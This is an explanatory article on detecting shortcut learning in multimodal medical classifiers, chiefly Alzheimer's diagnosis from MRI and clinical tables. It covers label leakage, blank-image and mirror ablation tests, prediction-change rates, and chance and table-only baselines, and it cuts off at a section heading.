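# Testing whether a multimodal medical classifier uses the image: blank-image tests, chance baselines and gradient isolation

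## What does it mean for a medical classifier to take a shortcut?

A multimodal medical classifier is a program that takes two or more kinds of data about a patient, such as a scan and a list of test results, and returns a diagnosis. Most current ones are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Shortcuts arise because the labels specify the right answer for each example but not which evidence should lead to it.

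Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut generally as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails once conditions change. Their medical example is a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital an image came from, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe the model as exploiting correlations that hold in the training data but have no causal connection to the diagnostic task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has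 no agreed formal definition. A workable definition for medicine is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the evidence the designers meant the model to use.

### One network, two inputs

Alzheimer's disease is a good running example because researchers have built many such classifiers for it. The network receives a T1-weighted MRI scan of the brain (a standard anatomical scan that shows tissue loss) and a table of patient data such as age, sex, education and cognitive test scores. It classifies the patient as cognitively normal (CN), as having mild cognitive impairment (MCI, an intermediate stage that does not always lead to dementia) or as having Alzheimer's disease (AD).

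Write $x$ for the scan, $t$ for the table and $y$ for the correct diagnosis. An image branch $E_I$ turns the scan into a feature vector, which is just a list of numbers, and a table branch $E_T$ does the same for the table. A fusion head $g$ takes both vectors and produces three scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(E_I(x),\, E_T(t))\big)$$

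In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) built a model whose image branch compresses about two million voxels into 128 numbers and whose table branch expands seven variables into 64. In the simpler of their two designs, the fusion head joins the two outputs end to end and classifies the resulting 192 numbers, so the scan and the table are not combined before that point. Some designs add an image-only head, a small classifier that predicts from $E_I(x)$ alone. Nicolae and Mocanu (2026) use one in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* to see what their image branch has learned by itself.

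Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside $E_I$, $E_T$ and $g$. They start out random or are copied from another trained network. For each training patient, the network computes $p$, and a loss function measures the error. This is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is the rate at which $L$ changes as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, through $g$ and into both branches. An optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over thousands of batches. Because $L$ depends only on $p_y$, a network that reaches a given $p_y$ using the table has the same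 loss as one that reaches it using the scan.

### Three ways to score it

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly. When one class is common, a model can score well by always predicting that class. Brima and colleagues used 1,703 scans from OASIS-3, a brain-imaging collection from Washington University that researchers often use as an outside test. Of these scans, 1,323 came from cognitively normal (CN) people, so a program that always answered CN would be 78% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share correct within each class, so with three classes the same program would score one third.

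AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. With two classes, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With three classes, researchers usually compute AUC for each class against the other two and average the results. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off between two diagnoses, so it can favor a different model than accuracy does. When Brima and colleagues tested models on telling MCI from AD in OASIS-3, the image-only model had an accuracy of 0.776 and the table-only model 0.407, but their AUCs were 0.567 and 0.791. (They report micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each patient has one label.) A program that always answered MCI would match the image model's accuracy,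 since 295 of the 380 scans were MCI.

### Where the labels come from

Most of this work draws on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private study that Michael Weiner has led since its launch in 2003. It follows people aged 55 to 90 with repeated scans, biomarkers and cognitive tests. The networks learn to predict ADNI's diagnoses, $y$, so how ADNI makes those diagnoses matters.

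Clinicians assign each participant to a group at a screening visit. Two instruments do much of the work. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short cognitive test scored from 0 to 30, with higher scores better. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is a clinician's graded judgement of impairment, with 0 for none. ADNI's *Study Cohort Information* gives the CDR criteria, and *Conversion to Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Disease Dementia Related to Apathy* gives the MMSE ranges alongside them:

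| Group | CDR | MMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 0 | 24–30 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.5 | 24–30 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.5 or 1 | 20–26 |

A third test, Logical Memory, asks the participant to recall a short story after a delay, and its cut-offs depend on years of education. For the current phase of the study, Mayo Clinic's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative 4* lists a maximum score of 11 out of 25 for an MCI participant with sixteen or more years of education, and 6 for one with seven or fewer. The education column is therefore part of the rule, even though it looks like ordinary demographic data.

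A model that receives these scores can learn the labelling rule and apply it, with accuracy that depends on the score. At enrolment, the CDR alone separates the normal group from the other two without error. The MMSE cannot separate CN from MCI, whose permitted ranges are identical, but it nearly separates CN from AD, because only scores from 24 to 26 are allowed in both groups. The table-only model of Brima and colleagues, whose seven variables include the baseline MMSE, reached an AUC of 0.999 for CN versus AD. They acknowledge that its contribution may reflect closeness to the label more than disease biology.

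The criteria have changed between phases of the study, and more than one diagnosis can serve as the label. *Predicting Early Stages Of Alzheimer's Disease And Identifying Key Biomarkers* (2026) distinguishes the screening diagnosis from the one ADNI records at each later visit. The screening diagnosis presumably overlaps most with the enrolment rule. A later diagnosis may depart from the cut-offs, though the clinician making it will usually have seen similar scores.

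### Three different faults

A good score from a network with two inputs can hide three faults, and they are easy to run together.

One kind of shortcut is to rely on the tabular data, so that the image makes no difference to the predictions. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example. The full model diagnosed with an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.935 without the MRI input and 0.664 without the clinical inputs. The diagnosis branch received no cognitive test scores, including the CDR and MMSE, so the table's advantage did not come from repeating the tests behind the label. The MRI input added so little because only 219 of the 2,649 participants had a scan, and the table already held brain volumes that other software had measured on MRI. Nobody did anything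 improper, but a reader who saw only "multimodal, 0.936" would overestimate how much the image contributed.

Another fault is label leakage, where the table contains a variable that clinicians used to assign the diagnosis. Nicolae and Mocanu classified 63 ADNI test scans into the three groups. Their accuracy was 58.7% with the image alone and 87.3% with four cognitive measures added, including the MMSE and a summed version of the CDR. They call the higher figure an upper bound and don't attribute the difference to better image reading.

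Researchers disagree about which clinical tests to remove from a classifier's inputs. Warren and Moustafa (2026), in *Functional and Clinical*, combined functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, with clinical tests in 52 people, half of them patients. They excluded the instruments ADNI used for diagnosis but kept others, including the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and a word-list memory test. Accuracy was 90% with the tests and 58% from the scans alone. None of the remaining tests assigned the label, so there was no leak under the strict definition, but a patient who fails one memory test will usually fail another. Nicolae and Mocanu place the same word-list test in their highest leakage category, and Otapo and colleagues prohibit all cognitive and functional tests for diagnosis. The wider ban is better for measuring what the scan contributes.

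In the remaining fault, the predictions do depend on the image, but on the wrong feature of it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) collects examples from earlier work: the make of the MRI scanner, chest drains on X-rays, and surgical ink on photographs of skin. The edge that skull-stripping software leaves in brain MRI may be another. A chest drain predicts lung disease well because doctors insert drains in people already diagnosed, so it doesn't help find the disease in anyone else.

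### Saying first what the model should use

None of these counts as a fault until someone has said what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left. The network could solve the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and testing it on similar pictures cannot show which it uses. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape, so Geirhos and colleagues describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder".

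Whether a medical classifier is taking a shortcut depends on what it is meant to do. A memory clinic that wants the best diagnosis from everything on file should let the model use the MMSE. Nicolae and Mocanu agree that cognitive scores are legitimate clinical inputs that a deployed system may well use. But if a company claims to detect Alzheimer's disease from MRI, its model is taking a shortcut when it relies on those scores. The same input can also be a shortcut for one task and legitimate for another within a single model. Otapo and colleagues exclude cognitive tests from the branch that gives today's diagnosis but allow them in the branch that forecasts decline over the next three years, because today's test scores played no part in defining that future outcome.

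So the designers need to write down the intended input, the evidence the decision should rest on, before they run any test. If they write it down afterwards, they can end up treating whatever the model used as the intended input.

### Reliance and information

People confuse a model's reliance on an input with the information in that input, even when the intended input is clear. Reliance is how much a trained model's predictions change when someone alters that input. Information is how well a model trained on that input alone can predict the label.

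Suppose one column of the table always equals the diagnosis, and a network trained on scans alone would be right 75% of the time. A network trained on both can copy the column and be right every time. Its answer then stays the same when it is given another patient's scan, so it doesn't rely on the image at all, even though the image carries enough information for 75% accuracy. Conversely, a network that has memorised a few dozen scans may change its answer with every new scan and still be right no more often than chance.

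T1 scans certainly contain information about Alzheimer's disease. *AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) sorted people into the three groups using a T1 scan and, where available, brain measurements from that type of scan, but no cognitive scores. Its AUC was 0.745 on ADNI and 0.780 on OASIS-3. Brima and colleagues got a similar 0.764 on ADNI from images alone. Their image-only AUC on OASIS-3 was much higher, at 0.910, but this is hard to reconcile with the 0.671 and 0.567 their image-only models got there on CN against MCI and MCI against AD, so *AdaptAD*'s 0.780 looks like the safer estimate.

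Any such number is only a lower bound on the information in the image, because it depends on the network that extracts it. Nicolae and Mocanu mention that a 3D image network beat their slice-by-slice one by about 20 points in a preliminary comparison. They also found that the same image branch seemed to learn less when they trained it alongside cognitive scores than alongside brain volumes. A lower bound on information also doesn't measure how much a model relies on the image. On ADNI, the fused models of Brima and colleagues scored 0.850 and 0.855, below the 0.879 of the model that used the table alone, and we can't tell from these scores how much either fused model depended on the scan.

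### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a clinic buys a tool that is marketed as reading brain scans but bases its output only on the patient's memory test score. The patient has a scan that contributes nothing to the result. The doctor, who already knows the score, sees that the tool's output matches it and mistakes this for independent confirmation, so the same evidence is counted twice. The harm is worst when the score is misleading, as it can be for someone with little schooling or a poor command of the test's language, because the scan was supposed to provide a check on the score.

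Such a tool may also perform poorly on data from other sources. When Brima and colleagues moved their CN-against-MCI models from ADNI to OASIS-3, where recruitment and diagnostic procedures differ, the table-only model's AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.563, close to chance. The two fused models fell similarly, from 0.886 and 0.864 to 0.565 and 0.574. The image-only model fell less, from 0.754 to 0.671, which took it from the lowest AUC of the four to the highest. This pattern is what one would expect if the fused models were relying on the table, but the cohorts differ in too many ways for it to prove that they were.

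## What happens when the image is blanked?

Moving a model from ADNI to OASIS-3 changes too many things at once to show which input it relies on. In a blank-image test, the tester changes only the image, giving a trained network the same uninformative one for every patient. Each patient's tabular data stays the same, and the tester measures how much of the network's performance remains.

### The procedure

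1. Fix the trained weights and switch off any randomness left over from training.
2. Run the network on the real test pairs $(x_i, t_i)$. Save every patient's class probabilities and predicted class, and compute the score $S(x,t)$, which can be accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUC.
3. Replace every scan with one blank image $x_0$, such as a uniform grey volume, and keep each patient's own table.
4. Run the network again, save the same outputs and compute $S(x_0,t)$.
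5. Report the drop in the score, the share of patients whose predicted class changed, and the confusion matrix from each run.

In symbols, with $n$ patients and $\hat y$ for the predicted class, the drop $D$ and the prediction-change rate $C$ are

$$D = S(x,t) - S(x_0,t), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i,t_i) \neq \hat y(x_0,t_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a patient whose two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. The confusion matrix is a grid of true diagnoses against predicted ones, and it shows which way the changed patients moved. Computing $C$ doesn't require the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could measure it on its own unlabelled scans before buying a product.

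The mirror test keeps each scan and replaces every table with the same neutral one, $t_0$, for instance the average of each numerical column and the most common value of each category. It gives a second drop, $S(x,t) - S(x,t_0)$. The two drops together tell more than either alone:

| | Score holds with a neutral table | Score falls with a neutral table |
|---|---|---|
| **Score holds with a blank image** | Either input is enough | The network relies on the table |
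| **Score falls with a blank image** | The network relies on the scan | The network needs both, or the substitutes disrupt it |

If the score holds up when either the image or the table is blanked on its own, the network may be getting much the same information from both, so it can do without either one. Someone who blanked only the image could wrongly conclude that the image branch had learned nothing.

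### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose a test set has 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 who are cognitively normal, and three models each classify 90% of them correctly. When the images are blanked, accuracy falls to 89% for Model A, 70% for Model B and 50% for Model C.

Model A still classifies 178 people correctly when the image is blanked, so its 90% accuracy is not evidence that it uses the scans. A company that sells it as a scan reader needs other evidence. The test doesn't show that the scans lack useful information.

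Model B gets 140 right when the image is blanked, so at least 40 people received a different answer and the network does rely on the image. But the 20-point drop doesn't measure how much diagnostic information the scan adds. The network probably wasn't trained on blank images, so some of the 40 additional errors may come from the unfamiliar input. The drop would also be the same if the network had been using the image to identify the make of the scanner.

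Model C classifies 100 of the 200 patients correctly, the same score it would get by giving everyone the same diagnosis. The confusion matrix helps explain this score. If it shows 200 predictions of Alzheimer's disease, the blank image has shifted the output so far that no patient's table can change the prediction. If it shows 50 errors in each group, the predictions still vary but no longer track the disease. In either case, Model C may be using only the scan, which the mirror test can check by keeping the scan and substituting a neutral table. If accuracy stays at 90%, Model C uses only the scan. If it falls to 50% again, Model C needs both inputs or can't process either substitute properly.

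### How a steady score can hide changed predictions

Model A lost two correct answers in total, but more than two people may have changed diagnosis. Let $a$ be the number whose prediction went from right to wrong and $b$ the number whose prediction went from wrong to right. With accuracy as the score and two classes,

$$D = \frac{a-b}{n}, \qquad C = \frac{a+b}{n}$$

For Model A, $a - b = 2$. The network made 20 errors on real images, so $b$ can be anything from 0 to 20. If $b$ is 0, blanking changed the diagnosis for two patients (1%). If $b$ is 20, 22 correct answers became wrong and all 20 errors became right, so the diagnosis changed for 42 patients (21%). Blanked accuracy is 89% in both cases. In the second case, the network relies on the scan for about a fifth of its patients, but the scan raises accuracy by only one percentage point. With three classes, even more diagnoses can change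 without affecting accuracy, because a patient can move from one wrong diagnosis to another.

The change rate can also understate the image's influence, because it counts only predictions that switch from one answer to another. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked a medical vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and answers in text) yes-or-no questions about 3,199 chest X-ray cases. They then replaced each X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The model's answer changed on 4.26% of trials when it also had the radiologist's report, and on 20.94% when it didn't. They also tracked the model's relative odds of "yes" and "no", using a slightly different prompt. With the report present, swapping the image flipped only 4.7% of answers but shifted the odds by a factor of more than about 1.6 on 32.2% of trials.

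A low change rate can also occur because the model gives the same answer whatever the image shows. With that same prompt and no report, the model never changed its answer on two of the questions, about collapsed lung tissue and medical devices, because it answered yes on nearly every trial. It had no report to follow in these trials, so a change rate of zero doesn't by itself show that the model is relying on the report's text.

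The predictions themselves can explain a model's accuracy on blank images. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports an example from bowel tissue slides with nine possible classes. On a plain grey image, a prompt that asked for the three likeliest classes produced an accuracy of 0.111, or one in nine. Nearly all of that accuracy came from one answer, which the model returned on 1,781 of 1,800 calls: background 70%, fat 20% and debris 10%, a reasonable guess for an empty slide. A prompt that asked for all nine classes produced only zeros, so its accuracy of 0 reflected the lack of a usable answer rather than wrong answers. When random noise replaced the grey image, both prompts scored 0.111.

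Models that can reply in words need a separate count of refusals. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) includes a grey-image control on 183 cases with a lesion. Neither of two small models reported the lesion when shown a grey image, so they would get the same simple score. But MedScope-4B answered "absent" every time, while Qwen3.5-4B asked for a better image in 81.4% of cases, a response a doctor would much prefer.

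### Blanking a network or training another one

Many papers report an "ablation", in which researchers remove something and measure the drop in performance. They can ablate an image in two ways. They can blank it at test time, which keeps the trained network and changes only its input, or they can train a new network without the image, as Brima and colleagues did for their table-only model. The new network can learn to get more out of the table, so it will often do better than the original network does with a blank image.

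Blanking the image shows how much a trained model relies on it, which is what a hospital that has already bought the system needs to know. A hospital deciding whether the scans are worth paying for needs to know how much information the image adds, and measuring that requires retraining the model without it. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) set one branch of a trained heart model to zero to learn how a deployed system behaves when an input is missing. They note that retraining would instead show how good a model built for one input can be.

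The two experiments can give very different numbers. In *Mitigating Text Dominance in Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Hussain, Masood and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect 14 findings from a chest X-ray and the radiologist's report on it. The report plays the part that the table plays in Alzheimer's classification. They tested one set of trained weights on 3,955 pairs, with both inputs and with each input removed, and averaged the AUC over the findings:

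| Network and inputs | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on both, tested on both | 0.9957 |
| Trained on both, tested on the report alone | 0.9955 |
| Trained on both, tested on the X-ray alone | 0.5804 |
| Trained and tested on the X-ray alone | 0.7896 |

Removing the X-ray lowered performance by only 0.0002, so the network barely relied on it. The X-rays did contain useful information, as the result of 0.7896 shows. The radiology report's near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also came from radiology reports. This is close to label leakage, although Hussain and colleagues did not measure how much of the result it explains.

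Both X-ray results are labeled "Image-Only", so a reader who saw only the 0.5804 could easily mistake it for a measure of how much information a chest X-ray contains. Even as a measure of this network's image branch, 0.5804 is ambiguous. The branch may have learned little, or it may have learned useful features that the fusion head can't use when the report is missing.

As a proposed remedy, Hussain and colleagues trained another version of the network that sometimes lost an input, the report 30% of the time and the X-ray 15%, with a fusion head that learned how to weight the two. Its AUC from the X-ray alone rose to 0.7697, nearly as high as the separately trained model's. With the report alone it scored 0.9957, and with both inputs 0.9958. The new network could use the X-ray when it had no report, but the X-ray still made almost no difference to its score when it had one. They describe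 the result as a 45.6% reduction in the gap between text and image. This is a real gain for patients who have no report, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the X-ray when a report is available.

A blanking test that reports only F1 or accuracy can exaggerate the damage. With the report removed, the original network had an AUC of 0.694 when all findings were pooled, so it could still rank patients to some extent, but its F1 was 0.0033. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true findings a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The cut-offs for a positive result had been set with both inputs present, and without the report almost nothing reached them, so the network detected almost nothing.

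It is sometimes unclear which experiment a paper reports. In *Vision-Core Guided Contrastive Learning for Balanced Multi-modal Prognosis Prediction of Stroke*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined brain MRI, a clinical table and a written description to predict outcomes for 729 stroke patients. To remove an input, they changed the data-loading code to return a "zero matrix", but they don't say whether they then retrained the network. The AUC was 81.1% with all three inputs, 79.4% without the image and 77.6% with the table alone. If they retrained, the 1.7-point drop without the image estimates what the image adds to the other inputs, but if they didn't, it shows how little one trained network relied on the image.

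The methods section doesn't specify whether the image was zeroed at test time or the network was retrained on the text alone, but the text-only accuracy offers a weak clue. It was 38.9%, although always predicting a poor outcome would have scored about 68%. A retrained network would be unlikely to do so much worse than that, which suggests the image was zeroed at test time. However, the training data also included added copies of the rarer class, which could have biased a retrained network toward that class and lowered its accuracy too.

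In both of the stroke study's experiments, a network that loses the image but keeps the text still has evidence from the scan, because a language model wrote the descriptions by looking at the MRI scans. Removing everything that came from the scan leaves only the table, which scores 77.6%, and raises the scan's apparent contribution from 1.7 points to 3.5. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 2 points for the full model and 4 for the table alone. Blanking the image also leaves scan evidence in place when an Alzheimer's table includes brain volumes measured on MRI.

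### Seven combinations of inputs in Alzheimer's disease

The most complete blanking study of Alzheimer's classification is *MEMOIR-VLM*, in which Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained one network on 1,889 people from ADNI and tested it on another 474. The network takes a T1 scan, a diffusion scan (which measures how water moves in the brain and reflects the condition of its nerve fibers) and a set of clinical data, mostly cognitive scores. Each input has its own branch, followed by a gate that multiplies the branch's feature vector by one when open or zero when closed, so closing a gate blanks the features rather than the image itself. During training, the researchers closed the T1 gate 10% of the time, the diffusion gate 30% and the clinical gate 5%, so the network was already trained on cases with missing inputs.

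With three gates there are seven ways to leave at least one open. They tried all seven without changing any weights:

| Inputs left on | Balanced accuracy, three diagnoses | Average error in age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| T1, diffusion and clinical | 0.707 | 6.31 |
| T1 and clinical | 0.692 | 6.34 |
| Diffusion and clinical | 0.701 | 6.49 |
| Clinical alone | 0.700 | 6.57 |
| T1 and diffusion | 0.598 | 6.10 |
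| T1 alone | 0.587 | 6.17 |
| Diffusion alone | 0.388 | 6.46 |

Blanking both scans lowered the balanced accuracy from 0.707 to 0.700, a difference of about three patients. The reverse test, which kept the scans and closed the clinical gate, gave 0.598, well above the one third expected from guessing. The image branches had learned something about the disease, but most of it did not help a network that already had the cognitive scores. The figure for diffusion alone means little, since 295 of the 474 people had no diffusion scan and the network presumably had to classify them without any data.

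These numbers come from a version of the network with label leakage, because its clinical inputs included the summed CDR. Gidwani and colleagues noticed this, removed the variable and retrained the network. It then scored 0.666 with clinical data alone, 0.701 with the diffusion scan added, and 0.682 with all three inputs. Imaging therefore contributed more in the corrected network than the earlier 0.700 and 0.707 suggest, although the inputs still included MMSE and other cognitive scores.

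The small overall gain from diffusion hides many changed predictions. Opening the diffusion gate corrected 29 wrong diagnoses and made 12 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 17. All 41 changes were among the 179 people who had a diffusion scan, since the gate had no effect on anyone else. In that group, at least 23% of predictions changed, and balanced accuracy rose by 0.071, compared with 0.034 across everyone. A blanking test should always include a result for only the patients who had the image.

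The 0.034 difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.060, and Gidwani and colleagues had named this comparison in advance. But it was the only one of ten comparisons whose interval excluded zero, and it comes from a single training run. A more obvious test of imaging is to compare clinical data alone with all three inputs, which gave a gain of 0.016 with an interval from −0.031 to 0.062. A small separate network trained on the clinical data alone also scored 0.705, so the diffusion scan may only have made up for a clinical branch that was getting too little from its own inputs. The authors don't claim that imaging improved diagnosis.

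They do claim that imaging improved the estimation of age, for which cognitive scores are much less informative. The two scans together gave an average error of 6.10 years, against 6.57 for the clinical data. A paired comparison, apparently from the corrected network, put the advantage at 0.63 years, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.11. But neither did well. The test group's ages had a standard deviation of 7.8 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would give an average error of roughly 6.2 years, if the ages follow a bell curve.

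The network also classified sex poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575, whereas models trained on brain MRI usually exceed 90%. Gidwani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their image branches were under-trained. This limits what the experiment can show about MRI, because blanking a weak image branch will barely reduce performance, however much information the scans contain.

### A case where the scan mattered more

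The clinical table isn't always the most useful input. In *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer*, Ruffini, Caruso and colleagues (2026) predicted survival in 179 patients from CT scans, microscope slides of the tumour and a clinical table. They scored their models with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner, multiplied by 100 so that random ranking scores 50. The model with all three inputs scored 74.4.

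The researchers then hid one input at a time for a growing share of the test patients. Hiding the table changed the score little, even when it was hidden for every patient. Hiding the slides for every patient lowered the score to about 70. Hiding the CT scans lowered it most, though it stayed above 66 even with all of them hidden. Because there were so few patients, the standard error on the full model's score was 4.3 points, so the ranking of the three inputs is suggestive at best.

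One likely reason for the contrast with Alzheimer's disease is that nobody used the table to define the outcome. CT was also more predictive than the table. When Ruffini and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each input separately, CT scored 68.8 and the table 65.5.

The result depended on which other inputs the network had. Hiding the table did not harm the larger model, but a smaller model that used only slides and the table relied almost entirely on the table. Hiding the table lowered the smaller model's C-index to about 52, close to random, while hiding the slides left it at about 70. A blanking result therefore applies only to one trained network with one set of inputs, and it doesn't support a general claim such as "CT matters more than clinical data".

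In the same experiments, the three-input model scored lowest when about 75% of patients were missing their CT scan, and partly recovered when all of them were. A plausible explanation is that the C-index compares patients with each other, and the model's risk scores for patients with and without a scan may not be on the same scale. That is a good reason to blank every image in the test set rather than only some. The model that used slides and CT scored about 40 without the slides, which is worse than random ranking, although a network trained on CT alone reached 68.8. Lost information can't explain that gap, so the missing slides must have disrupted the way the network used the CT scan.

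### Failures that leave no visible sign

Even a large drop doesn't show whether the new errors would look suspicious to a doctor. Bui and colleagues built their framework to find out. Their example network uses an ultrasound scan and an electrical recording (ECG) to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. An ejection fraction of 40% or less indicates one type of heart failure, so it matters most that the estimate falls on the correct side of 40%.

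The framework labels each patient's estimate correct if it is on the right side of the cut-off of 40 and close to the true value, imprecise if it is on the right side but far from the true value, and critical if it is on the wrong side. It then removes an input and finds the patients whose estimates moved from the right side to the wrong side. The failure is loud if the new estimate $f$ is within a chosen distance $\kappa$ of the cut-off ($|f - 40| < \kappa$), because a borderline result may prompt a second check. Otherwise it is silent. For a patient with a true value of 35 and a $\kappa$ of 5, an estimate of 42 without the ultrasound would be a loud failure, while an estimate of 60 would be a silent one and the patient would probably be sent home.

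Bui and colleagues tested the effect of removing an input on artificial data in which they had made the ultrasound more informative than the ECG. Over 12 runs, removing the ultrasound raised the average error by 5.5 percentage points, and removing the ECG raised it by 1.8. The share of failures that were silent was nearly the same, at 0.31 without the ultrasound and 0.32 without the ECG. So the loss that reduces accuracy most is not necessarily the hardest to notice. Because the researchers built the pattern into the data, the test shows that their software works but provides little evidence about patients.

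On real data, they have so far reported only averages. In 245 test cases, the error rose from 10.3 points to 18.6 without the ultrasound and to 15.1 without the ECG. The number of silent failures is still unknown. Distance from the cut-off is also only a rough measure of uncertainty, because a network's output can be far from the cut-off and still be wrong for reasons no monitor would detect.

The same split would be easy to add to an Alzheimer's blanking test, which already saves every patient's probabilities. If blanking lowers a patient's probability of Alzheimer's disease from 0.95 to 0.45, a doctor may well ask for more tests, but probably not if it falls to 0.02. However, the framework counts only answers that become wrong, so a network that ignores the scan would pass perfectly, because blanking doesn't change its answers.

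## What scores should a blanked model be compared with?

Suppose a three-class Alzheimer's network has a balanced accuracy of 0.60 when every image is blank. That could be a collapse or no loss at all, depending on how well the other data predict the diagnosis. A tester needs to compare it with three scores: the chance level, which a model gets when its output carries no information about the diagnosis; the table-only baseline, from a separate model trained only on the table; and the full model's score on real images.

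### Chance level

Chance depends on the metric. Suppose a model ignores its inputs and answers class $k$ with probability $q_k$, whoever the patient is, and that a share $\pi_k$ of the patients belong to class $k$. The model is then right about a fraction $q_k$ of the patients in class $k$. Over $K$ classes, its expected scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k q_k, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k = \frac{1}{K}$$

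The $q_k$ sum to one, so balanced accuracy is $1/K$ however the model spreads its guesses. Plain accuracy depends on the guesses and is highest when the model always predicts the most common class, in which case it equals that class's share of the patients.

The scans that Nicolae and Mocanu took from ADNI-1, the first phase of the study, show how much the two can differ. About 289 scans are from normal people, 507 from people with MCI and 279 from people with Alzheimer's disease. A program that always answered MCI would be right for 507 of 1,075 scans, an accuracy of 47%, but its balanced accuracy would be 33%. Guessing the three classes equally often would give 33% on both measures. A network with 45% accuracy on these scans would therefore be less accurate than the program that always answers MCI.

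The chance AUC is 0.5 whatever the class sizes, because a score unrelated to the disease is equally likely to rank a patient with the disease above or below one without it. A tie counts as half correct.

### Blanking an image-only head

For a head that sees only the image, chance is the right comparison, but the result of the blanking test is known before anyone runs it. Let $h$ be the head, with all randomness switched off. Every patient gets the same blank image $x_0$, so every patient gets the same output:

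$$p_0 = \mathrm{softmax}\big(h(E_I(x_0))\big)$$

The largest entry of $p_0$ belongs to some class $c$, and the head assigns everyone to it. It is right for every patient in $c$ and wrong for everyone else, which gives a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{K}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{K}$$

Every pair of patients is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. Both values are exact for any test set that contains all the classes. Plain accuracy equals the share of patients in class $c$, which would be 27%, 47% or 26% in the ADNI-1 collection, depending on the class.

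An image-only head therefore passes the blank-image test automatically. A head that measures shrinkage of the hippocampus will score at chance when the images are blank, and so will one that recognises the make of the scanner or one with untrained random weights. The result shows that the code is wired correctly, but gives no evidence that the head has learned anything about the disease.

A failure is more useful because it means something other than the picture is reaching the head. A programmer may have joined the table features to the image vector by mistake. The software may pass on metadata such as the voxel size. It may also have blanked the brain tissue but kept each scan's dimensions or outline, so the supposedly identical images still differ.

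Before looking for such a route, the tester should compare the saved outputs, which should be the same for every patient apart from rounding. If they vary from run to run, the cause may be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. With dropout left on, the score will scatter around $1/K$ instead of equalling it. A hidden route would keep the score above chance across runs.

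### When the network still has the table

The proof doesn't apply to a fusion head, because its output can still vary with each patient's clinical data when the images are blank. A blanked network can therefore stay far above $1/K$ without using the images, as MEMOIR-VLM did when it scored 0.700 with both scans blanked. Comparing 0.700 with one third shows only that the clinical data are informative.

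The better comparison is with a model that learned from the table alone. Write $S_T$ for its score. The drop $D$ from the blank-image test then splits into two parts:

$$D = \underbrace{\big[S(x,t) - S_T\big]}_{\text{gain over the table}} + \underbrace{\big[S_T - S(x_0,t)\big]}_{\text{shortfall when blanked}}$$

The first part is how much better the full model does than a model that already uses the table well. The second is how much worse the blanked network does than that same model. It may do worse because it learned to take information from the scan that it could have taken from the table, or because the blank image disrupts it.

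Model B in the earlier example fell from 90% accuracy to 70% when its images were blanked. If a table-only model reaches 85% on the same patients, the images account for five of those 20 points, and retraining without images would recover the other 15. If the table-only model reaches 91%, the images don't improve accuracy, even though Model B relies on them.

A blanked network can also score higher than the table-only baseline. The most likely reason is that little effort went into the baseline. Training with images may instead have improved the table branch, or the table may contain useful information that the baseline didn't use.

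### How a weak baseline flatters the images

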